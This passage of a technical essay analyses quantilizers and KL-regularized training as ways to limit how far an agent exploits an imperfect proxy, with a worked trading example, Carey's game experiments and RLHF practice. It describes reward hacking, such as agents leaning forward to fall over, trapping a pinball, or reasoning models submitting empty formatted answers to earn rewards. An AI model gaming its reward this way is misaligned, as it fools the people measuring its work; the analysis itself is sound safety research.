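In the last case, any departure from the reference policy makes some action likelier and another less likely. The first could be far worse than its score and the second far better, by amounts that cancel under the reference policy, and then the agent loses without limit. (For the middle case, Carey's theorem as printed has no policy beating either of the two guarantees. That is too strong, since maximizing the proxy can beat copying. The proof shows only that no policy beats the higher one.)

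### Choosing the fraction

A smaller $q$ raises the expected proxy score and multiplies the possible harm. In the trading example, the top fraction $q$ of ordinary orders has an average score of $100 - 50q$, and the hack does $1/q$ units of expected harm, so the expected true utility is approximately

$$100 - 50q - \frac{1}{q}.$$

| $q$ | Probability of the hack | Average score of ordinary orders | Expected harm | Expected true utility |
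|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 1 in 140,000 | 93 | 7 | 86 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 20,000 | 99 | 50 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.95 | 1,000 | −900 |

The best value is $q = 1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. Below 0.02, the quantilizer does worse than the human traders.

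Finding the best $q$ requires knowing the expected harm under the reference policy, and the people running the agent could easily underestimate it. If they think it is 0.1 units instead of 1, they will choose $q = 0.045$ and get 75 units instead of 86. If they think it is 0.01, they will choose $q = 0.014$ and get 29. Quantilization's performance here degrades gradually as the estimate gets worse, unlike pessimism's.

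Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* describes how the best fraction depends on the proxy. If the proxy gives almost every action the same score, the agent has nothing to gain by departing from the reference policy, so copying it is best. If the reference policy's actions have no hidden cost, the agent can safely take the best-scoring one. Otherwise, quantilization helps if some fairly common actions score much higher than average.

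The bound is useless when the reference policy's expected harm is large. If human traders caused a crash with one order in 10,000, their expected harm would be 100 units per order, and a 0.01-quantilizer's could be as high as 10,000.

The cost bound can be useless even when the reference policy does well on average. Suppose each ordinary order has a side effect that the proxy ignores, worth either +10,000 or −10,000 units with equal probability. These cancel out on average for the human traders, but the bound includes only the harm, which averages 5,000 units per order. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the bound is therefore 500,000 units, fifty times the harm that any one side effect can do. If the side effects are unrelated to profit, the quantilizer will do about as well as before. If the most profitable orders are mostly the harmful ones, it will lose almost 10,000 units per order. According to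 MIRI, Taylor's paper acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ approximates a quantilizer without ranking every possible action. The agent draws $n$ actions from the reference policy and takes the one with the highest proxy score. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most $n$ times its reference probability. Its density ratio is therefore at most $n$, so the expected cost is at most $n$ times that of the reference policy.

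Best-of-100 thus has the same cap as a 0.01-quantilizer but uses it less efficiently. If scores are continuous, an action that outscores a share $t$ of the reference policy's actions gets a density ratio of $n\,t^{n-1}$. For $n = 100$, this is 100 at the very top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. The quantilizer gives every action above the 99th percentile a ratio of 100 and every action below it a ratio of zero. In the trading example, both take the hack about one time in 10,000, but best-of-100 averages 99.0 on ordinary orders and the quantilizer 99.5. Best-of-$n$ would need 199 draws to average 99.5, which would nearly double the cap.

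Drawing more samples and choosing at random among the best few closes most of this gap. With 1,000 draws and a random choice among the top ten, an action's density ratio is at most $1{,}000/10 = 100$, and ordinary orders average 99.45.

A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory LessWrong post, describes how to quantilize with a language model. Developers start from a model they trust, sample replies to estimate the score at the chosen percentile, then keep sampling until a reply exceeds that score. The commenter recommends best-of-$n$ as simpler and almost as good. Either way, a decision takes about $1/q$ samples, which is practical for $q = 0.01$ but not for one in a billion. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. This seems too pessimistic for moderate fractions, although another commenter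 under the introductory post expects a quantilized language model to perform too poorly to be worth using.

Another worry is that a clever system could fill the top fraction with thousands of trivial variations on a single dangerous action. It can't do this if the samples come from the reference policy, because the system that ranks the samples doesn't affect how often each kind appears. The variations matter only if the reference policy itself produces them.

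The other is that the very best scores are the most suspicious, so it might be safer to sample between, say, the 85th and 95th percentiles. In the trading example this would exclude the hack, which outscores every ordinary order. But a harmful order that scored 90 would be as likely as under a 0.1-quantilizer, and the average score would be lower. The band helps only if the large errors are concentrated at the very top.

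### Repeated decisions

The bound applies to one decision. An agent that quantilizes each of $T$ decisions separately can make a particular sequence of actions up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

This causes no trouble if the harms of the decisions add up, because each decision, and therefore the whole sequence, does at most $1/q$ times the reference policy's expected harm. But it can cause trouble when the harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose large sell orders make up 5% of human orders and are harmless individually, but ten in a row cause a crash. If human traders choose each order independently, this happens about once in ten trillion sequences of ten. If large sell orders also score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer picks one for half of its orders, and ten in a row happen about once in 1,000 sequences. The crash is then ten billion times more likely,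 although no single order is more than ten times more likely.

The agent can instead treat all ten orders as one action and sample from the best tenth of whole sequences. The crash is then at most ten times as likely as under the reference policy. The improvement is smaller, because a sequence of ten human orders is unlikely to be excellent throughout. The best tenth of sequences average about 66 units per order, while quantilizing each order separately averages 95.

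Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control treats a long series of decisions as a whole without giving up as much. It applies to finite Markov decision processes, which are models with a limited number of states and known probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Kosoy assumes that the hidden harm is a penalty attached to each state, with an average of at most $\eta$ under the reference policy. The quantilal policy gets the highest reward in the worst case over all such penalties. If $Z_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later times counting for less, this amounts to maximizing

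$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim Z_\pi}[R(s)] \;-\; \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_{\pi_0}(s)}.$$

The second term appears because the worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state whose share of time has increased most. With a single decision, this is ordinary quantilization, and with $\eta = 1$ in the trading example it gives the same $q = 0.14$ as before.

Kosoy proves that if later rewards are discounted at a constant rate, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, as with ordinary optimal policies. This policy generally has to randomize, whereas an ordinary optimal policy does not. An algorithm based on linear programming computes the quantilal policy in polynomial time, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

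The penalties must attach to states, so the designers have to include in the state whatever could cause harm. If the state includes a count of consecutive large sell orders, "ten in a row" becomes a state that the human traders almost never reach, and the agent incurs a very large penalty for visiting it often. Without the count, the penalty can't attach to the combination of orders, and the agent may cause the crash.

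### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study an agent that moves between states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In a few states the observed reward is corrupt, meaning it differs from the true reward. They compare agents by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the true rewards.

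They first prove that two natural agents can have almost the maximum regret. One maximizes the observed reward and may settle in a corrupt state. The other is a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward. Because it has no data that reveal which states are corrupt, it ends up preferring some particular value of the observed reward, which may occur in a corrupt state.

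Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, picks a random state from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. It has no human reference policy, since every state that qualifies is equally likely. Suppose there are $N$ states, at most $m$ of them corrupt, and at least $(1-\delta)N$ states have an observed reward of $\delta$ or more. In the worst case, all $m$ corrupt states qualify and are truly worth 0. The agent's average true reward is then at least

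$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

A higher threshold raises the reward from uncorrupted states but lets fewer of them qualify, so a corrupt state is more likely to be chosen. The best choice is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/N}$, which guarantees an expected true reward of at least $(1-\sqrt{m/N})^2$. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, at least 32 states qualify, and the regret is at most about 0.06.

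Everitt and colleagues stress that randomness helps because the corrupt states are the ones an optimizer seeks out. If corruption were spread randomly across states, choosing at random would not help.

The agent's performance also depends on what it samples from. In one of their examples, one action leads to a good state with a true reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A soft-max agent, which picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value, spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there. The quantilizing agent samples from states, so it picks the good one half the time. Sampling from high-scoring policies would fail for the same reason as soft-max, since many policies may exploit the same corrupt state.

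The bound is strongest when the agent can stay in any state it chooses, and it can become much weaker if the agent has to spend much of its time travelling between good states. Everitt and colleagues also define a general agent that samples policies in proportion to the number of different states their reward comes from. This agent has to evaluate every policy that depends only on the current state, and they describe the definition as suitable only for theory.

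### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization in three computer games with human demonstrations, changing each game so that the proxy differed from the true goal.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy | True utility | What an agent trained on the proxy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
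| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time and distance before the episode ends | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely |

For each game, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate it. The fractions ranged from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five random seeds each. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

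The quantilizers got more true reward than the proxy maximizers in all three games, although the theory did not guarantee this in any of them. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation, but larger fractions gave little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper.

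The theory would also have predicted the best result in Video Pinball, the only one of the three games where the proxy never underrates play and therefore the only one with a useful guarantee. Quantilization instead did best in Hopper, where leaning forward correlated with good performance in the human demonstrations, so the top fraction by lean was also better than average at the real task.

Carey names two sources of error that the theorems leave out. The quantilizers had only a sample of human play, and the networks only approximated the play they imitated. A network that imitates imperfectly can do things no demonstrator did, so the cap on density ratios no longer holds exactly. Small samples probably made this worse, since 1% of the Video Pinball demonstrations is only about four games.

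### Objections

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls quantilization risky because reducing the fraction seems to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the trading example, reducing $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average profit the operators see from 95 to 99.5 but lowers the expected true utility from 85 to −0.5. If they check 1,000 orders at the new setting, they have a 90% chance of seeing no crash, so they will probably see evidence for reducing $q$ further. The expected loss grows gradually as $q$ falls, but the operators see a long run of good results and then a disaster.

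The operators can avoid the temptation to change $q$ when profits rise by fixing it in advance, based on an estimate of the expected harm under the reference policy. But this harm is hard to estimate when nearly all of it comes from events too rare to show up in a test on human orders.

Another objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer that can output only about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. In a long list of strategies drawn at random from the reference policy, roughly one in $1/q$ belongs to the top fraction $q$, so naming the position of one takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. An optimizer with that many bits can therefore score as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the reference policy gives short strategies a reasonable share of its probability, the best $n$-bit strategy has a probability of about $2^{-n}$, and a quantilizer with $q$ slightly below that probability scores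 at least as well. So anyone who thinks that limiting a powerful optimizer to short outputs can't make it safe should distrust quantilizers too.

The equivalence is about proxy scores, though, and a quantilizer's safety comes from its cap on density ratios. An optimizer that picks the best strategy from a random list of 100 has a cap of 100, so it takes the trading hack one time in 10,000. An optimizer is dangerous when it can use its few bits to write a short program of its own design, which a reference policy based on human behaviour may almost never do. The objection has more force when $q$ is tiny. A fraction of 0.01 corresponds to 6.6 bits, but one in a million corresponds to 20, which is enough to single out the hack every time.

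*Embedded Agency* also objects that quantilization probably doesn't "tile", meaning that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds new agents. A similar worry is that an agent that accepts any good enough result might get one by building a maximizer. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the reference policy rarely does. The protection depends on how rarely the reference policy does it. If human engineers given the same task would write a maximizing program one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. If they would do it one time in 50, the cap allows the quantilizer to do it every time.

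*When to use quantilization* lists four conditions that a task must meet:

- Doing better than a human by a modest factor has to be enough.
- The designers must express everything important either in the proxy or in the demonstrations.
- The agent must not reduce the frequency of very large benefits that the proxy misses.
- The proxy must reward good actions enough to justify departing from imitation.

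Carey doubts that a fully general, autonomous task can meet the third condition, because its consequences could be enormous in either direction. Only imitation has a guarantee in that case. For narrower tasks, he considered the question open in 2019.

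## KL regularization: a price on departing from a reference policy

A quantilizer limits the density ratio of every action. KL regularization limits only an average of log density ratios, by charging the agent a price $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. The agent maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the agent copies the reference policy. In the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that RLHF typically uses this objective to keep a language model from exploiting the reward model's errors.

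### Deriving the best policy

The best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by an exponential of its score:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{U/\beta}\big].$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives $U(a) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

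$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives reply A with probability 0.9 and reply B with probability 0.1, and the proxy scores them 0 and 2. The best policy gives reply B 12% of the time at $\beta = 10$, 45% at $\beta = 1$ and 86% at $\beta = 0.5$. Only differences between scores matter, and each additional $2.3\beta$ of score makes an action ten times more likely relative to the others.

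### The reference policy as a prior

The solution has the form of Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as a prior over texts and $e^{U/\beta}$ as the evidence from the reward, so the best policy is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the posterior is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

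This reading explains why the penalty is useful even if the reward is perfect. An agent that only maximizes reward produces the single best-scoring text every time, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. A language model should produce varied text, and the prior preserves that variety. The reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Developers can train a model towards the posterior, or sample from the original model and discard unsuitable texts. A quantilizer fits the same scheme, with membership in the top fraction $q$ as the evidence.

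Under KL regularization, each extra unit of proxy score adds the same amount of evidence, even far above any score that people have checked. This is a weakness when the proxy is unreliable, because extreme scores are more likely to be mistakes. Designers who allowed for proxy errors would let the evidence level off at those scores. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view so far offers little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

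### Penalty and budget

A KL budget replaces the price with a fixed limit:

$$\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \le d.$$

The best policy has the same exponential form, with $\beta$ set so that the divergence equals $d$. A penalty and a budget can therefore produce the same policy for any fixed set of scores, but they respond differently when the scores change. Doubling every score has the same effect on a penalized agent as halving $\beta$, but has no effect on an agent with a budget. Under a penalty, a high enough score makes any departure worthwhile, whereas a budget keeps the divergence within $d$ however high the scores are.

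Language-model training mostly uses a penalty, though developers often choose it with a budget in mind. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes the penalty as a limit on divergence that developers have moved into the objective. Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, which amounts to setting a budget. Kwa and colleagues point out this practice and credit the method to Ziegler and colleagues.

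### Divergence per token and per output

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a reply $y$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log density ratio is a sum over tokens:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The KL divergence over whole replies is the average of this sum. Training can therefore apply the penalty token by token, even though the reward model usually scores only the finished reply.

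Summing the tokens' divergences sets a very different limit from averaging them. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that early RLHF subtracted the penalty from the reward, while training for reasoning often puts it in the training loss to avoid penalizing long replies. GRPO, a common algorithm for reasoning training, samples a group of answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. It divides each answer's penalty by the answer's length, so the same average per token permits a larger total in a longer answer. The reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was trained with answers of up to 32,768 tokens. At that length, an average of only 0.001 nats per token adds up to 33 nats, while making a one-in-a-million answer certain takes only 13.8.

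### Whether reasoning models still use a KL term

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether this training needs a KL term.

*DeepSeek-R1* kept a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, but replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. This limits how fast the policy changes between replacements, but not how far it ends up from the original model.

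Many others have dropped the term:

- *DAPO* (2025) removes it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, which makes the restriction unnecessary.
- *Magistral* (2025) reports that the policy moved far away even with the penalty, and that a copy of the reference model was not worth its computing cost.
- *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes continuing a training run with and without the penalty. With it, the divergence fell quickly towards zero and accuracy on a mathematics competition stopped improving much.
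- *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removal common practice and reports that it caused neither overoptimization nor instability.
- *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets $\beta$ to zero so that the model can learn things the base model rarely does, such as stopping its reasoning early.

Other recipes keep the KL penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) names two replications, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and improved substantially. *iGRPO* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) both include a penalty on every token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains need different strengths and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the penalty easily collapsed, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *APO* (2025), models that handle images as well as text learned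 reasoning tasks faster at first without the penalty, but their reasoning later declined and they did worse on general benchmarks.

These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't settle the matter. Most of the arguments also concern exploration, stability or forgetting rather than errors in the proxy. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) is an exception, because it ties the KL term to learned reward models. A reward model learns from data collected under a reference policy, which is a reason to stay close to that policy. A program that checks answers isn't more reliable near the reference policy, so the penalty may be unnecessary.

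That argument depends on how good the program is, because a reward computed by simple rules is still a proxy. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model learned to submit answers that followed the required format but contained no reasoning. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model sometimes earned it by repeating empty sections.

### How far a budget can raise a rare action

Suppose the reference policy takes some action with probability $p$, and a new policy takes it with probability $s$. The cheapest way to make this change is to leave the relative probabilities of all other actions alone. The divergence is then

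$$d = s\ln\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p}.$$

Any other policy with the same $s$ has at least this divergence. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) applies the same inequality to language models, where the divergence over whole outputs is at least the divergence between the probabilities of any set of events that the outputs are grouped into.

For small $p$, the formula is very nearly $s\ln(1/p)$ minus a correction between 0 and 0.69. A budget of $d$ nats can therefore raise the action's probability to roughly

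$$s \approx \frac{d}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

The rarity of the action affects the KL divergence only through a logarithm. If the trading hack were a thousand times rarer, one in a billion instead of one in a million, $\ln(1/p)$ would increase only from 13.8 to 20.7, so the same KL budget would still allow the hack about two-thirds as often.

A 0.01-quantilizer has a density ratio of 100, so its KL divergence is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. A policy with a KL budget of 4.6 nats can take the hack up to 38% of the time (the approximation gives 33%), compared with 0.01% for the quantilizer. The table compares the highest probability of the hack that each budget allows with the probability under a quantilizer with the same divergence.

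| KL divergence (nats) | Highest probability of the hack under a budget | Probability under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1 in 990,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 1 in 370,000 |
| 4.6 | 38% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 76% | 1 in 45 |
| 13.8 | 100% | 100% |

A KL limit of 0.01 nats lets a policy take the hack about 1,600 times as often as the human traders do, for an expected harm of about 1,600 units per order. A sample of a few hundred orders from this policy would look almost identical to one from the human traders. A quantilizer's constraint is stricter because it caps density ratios at $1/q$, which also limits the divergence to at most $\ln(1/q)$. A small divergence does not guarantee any cap on density ratios.

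The KL budget permits the hack, and the proxy rewards it. In the trading example, the policy that scores best on the proxy within 4.6 nats of the reference policy uses part of the budget on better ordinary orders and takes the hack 31% of the time. Its expected true utility is about −310,000, compared with −0.5 for the 0.01-quantilizer.

### How a penalty fails

Under a penalty, the hack's probability depends on how its score compares with the price. Suppose for simplicity that every other action scores 0 and the hack scores $R$. The solution gives the hack a probability of

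$$s = \frac{p\,e^{R/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{R/\beta}}.$$

| $R/\beta$ | Probability of the hack |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 13.8 | 50% |
| 17 | 96% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

The midpoint is at $R/\beta = \ln(1/p) = 13.8$. Always taking the hack incurs a penalty of $13.8\beta$, the maximum possible for it, whether the hack does one unit of harm or a million. In the Bayesian reading, the prior odds against the hack are a million to one, and 13.8 nats of evidence cancel them.

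The change is abrupt because the score is in an exponent. With $R = 200$, lowering $\beta$ from 20 to 11.8 raises the hack's probability from 2% to 96%. An error that inflates the hack's proxy score has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. If the designers choose $\beta = 20$ and the hack's proxy score turns out to be 340 instead of 200, its probability is again 96%.

In the full trading example, the hack competes with ordinary orders that score up to 100, so the change comes at a lower price:

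| $\beta$ | Probability of the hack | Average score of ordinary orders | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 230,000 | 58 | 54 |
| 50 | 1 in 59,000 | 66 | 49 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,300 | 81 | −670 |
| 10 | 18% | 90 | −180,000 |
| 8 | 77% | 92 | −770,000 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 95 | −1,000,000 |

The best $\beta$ is about 85 and gives an expected true utility of 54, only 5 units more than the human traders get. The best quantilizer gets 86. A quantilizer gives a hack that scores 200 the same density ratio as an order that scores 99, whereas exponential weighting always gives the hack a higher ratio. At $\beta = 20$, the hack's density ratio is about 150 times that of the best ordinary order. A $\beta$ low enough to improve ordinary trading much is therefore also low enough to make the hack common.

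### Why developers use KL anyway

KL regularization forbids anything that the reference policy never does. If $\pi_0(a) = 0$ and the new policy ever takes $a$, the divergence is infinite, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes. Language models give nearly every text some tiny probability, so for them the penalty is steep but finite. It can still be very effective against nonsense. Kwa and colleagues searched automatically for strings of tokens that a reward model scores highly, and their best one had a probability of about $e^{-1340}$ under the reference model. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. Producing a reply with a reference probability of one in a million 1% of the time adds less than 0.1 nats. KL regularization therefore guards well against outputs that are extremely unlikely under the reference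 policy, but does little to prevent those that are merely rare.

The KL penalty also treats rare good actions and rare bad ones alike, which limits what training can achieve. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the reference model sometimes answers wrongly, the best policy under the ordinary penalty does too. It proposes penalizing only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, so that a model can abandon wrong answers without penalty. This needs a reliable way to tell which answers are correct. If the checker accepts a hack, the hack counts as a correct answer, and the model can make it more likely, in proportion with the other accepted answers, without penalty.

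The closed-form solution is useful in practice. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, its derivation rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. For two replies $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the unknown $Z$ cancels:

$$U(a) - U(b) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \ln\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right].$$

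Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers $a$, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that $\beta$ then determines the divergence, because training moves towards the best policy for that $\beta$. The proxy remains, now implicit in the policy, and misleading comparisons still distort it.

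KL divergence also adds up over a series of decisions, which makes it easy to penalize, whereas density ratios multiply. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which concerns agents that use websites, writes the total for an episode as the sum of the rewards minus $\beta$ times the log density ratio at each step. In the example where ten large sell orders in a row cause a crash, a 0.1-quantilizer raised the probability of a large sell order from 5% to 50% at each step. That is a KL divergence of 0.83 nats per order and 8.3 nats for all ten, so a limit on the total would capture the accumulated change, which a limit on each order would not. But a limit on the total protects against rare events no better than any other KL limit. Even a limit of one nat for the whole sequence could let the probability of the crash rise from one in ten trillion to about 4%.

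## The errors each method guards against

Each of the three methods is the best reply to an imagined adversary who chooses the proxy's errors. The agent picks a policy $\pi$. The adversary sees its probabilities, though not which action the agent will draw, and assigns an error $X(a)$ to every action from a set that the designers consider possible. Since $V = U - X$, the agent can count on an expected true utility of

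$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \max_X\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[X].$$

The second term is the worst case. Each method subtracts the worst case for a different set of errors.

### Limits on each error and on the average error

Pessimism assumes that the error at each option is at most some width, $|X(a)| \le w(a)$. The adversary's best choice is to set every error to its limit, so the worst-case expected error is the average width, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$. The agent then maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U - w]$, so it always takes the option with the highest lower bound. It gains nothing by randomizing because the adversary's choice doesn't depend on the policy. Under the other two methods' error sets, the adversary can move the error to whichever actions the agent has made much more likely, so the agent does better by spreading its choices.

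Quantilization assumes that the error is never negative and averages at most $c$ under the reference policy. Write $\rho(a) = \pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ for the density ratio. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\rho X] \;\le\; c\,\max_a \rho(a).$$

The adversary reaches this limit by putting all the error, of size $c/\pi_0(a)$, on the action with the largest density ratio. The trading hack is almost exactly this error, with $c$ about 1. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score for any given cap on density ratios. The best reply to the adversary is therefore a quantilizer, and the only remaining choice is its fraction.

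### A limit on the exponential moment

For the KL penalty, the relevant quantity is the exponential moment of the error, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{X/\beta}]$. The derivation of the best KL-regularized policy works for any score, so it also works with the error $X$ in place of the proxy $U$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{X/\beta}\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_X),$$

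where $\pi_X$ is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{X/\beta}$. The last term is never positive, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi_X$. The largest value of the left side over all policies is therefore $\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{X/\beta}]$, which is the Donsker–Varadhan identity. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \;\le\; \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{X/\beta}\big].$$

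If the exponential moment is at most 1, the worst case is exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The adversary reaches it with $X(a) = \beta\ln\rho(a)$, whose exponential moment is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\rho] = 1$. If the limit is instead $K > 1$, the worst case grows by $\beta\ln K$ for every policy, which weakens the guarantee without changing which policy is best. Hahami and colleagues use the same identity for a different adversary, which distorts the belief about a single reply's reward.

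In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) derive this set of errors for agents that act over many steps. They also show that against the best policy, the adversary's errors make every action look equally good, because $U(a) - X(a)$ equals the constant $\beta\ln Z$. In the trading example with $\beta = 100$, this makes every order worth 54 units. The adversary's error on the hack is 146 units, while the real error is 1,000,200.

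The adversary can lower the reward for some actions only by raising it for others, because an exponential moment of at most 1 implies an average error of at most zero under the reference policy. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where a pill is worth +5 and each step into water is worth −1. Next to the pill, the adversary reduces the reward for stepping towards it and increases the reward for stepping towards the water. A higher KL penalty per nat allows larger errors, so the policy is robust to more of them but has a lower expected reward.

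A limit of $K$ on the exponential moment implies that the probability of an error above $x$ is at most $K e^{-x/\beta}$. Each additional $\beta$ of error must be about 2.7 times rarer. The hack breaks this pattern badly unless $\beta$ is enormous:

| $\beta$ | Guaranteed expected true utility |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 47 |
| 100,000 | −2,100 |
| 85 | about −1,000,000 |

At $\beta = 500{,}000$ the agent nearly copies the human traders, and its average ordinary order improves by 0.002 units. The best value in the example, $\beta = 85$, has no useful guarantee and works only because the hack's score happens to be a moderate 200. For heavy-tailed errors, the exponential moment is infinite at every $\beta$. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a family of stronger penalties for this case.

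### A limit on the variance

One member of that family is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(\rho-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho] - 1.$$

Suppose the error has mean $m$ and standard deviation at most $\sigma$ under the reference policy. Since $\rho - 1$ averages zero there, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

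$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - m = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(\rho-1)(X-m)\big] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The adversary reaches this limit by making $X - m$ proportional to $\rho - 1$. The worst error therefore grows in proportion to the density ratio, whereas under the KL penalty it grows only with the ratio's logarithm. If the agent makes an action 10,000 times more likely, the penalty on it is $9.2\beta$ under KL and about $10{,}000\beta$ under chi-squared. A quantilizer forbids any increase by more than a factor of $1/q$.

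A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99. If each of these numbers serves as a limit by itself, they allow very different probabilities of the hack:

| Limit | Highest probability of the hack | The same for a hack 1,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of at most 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
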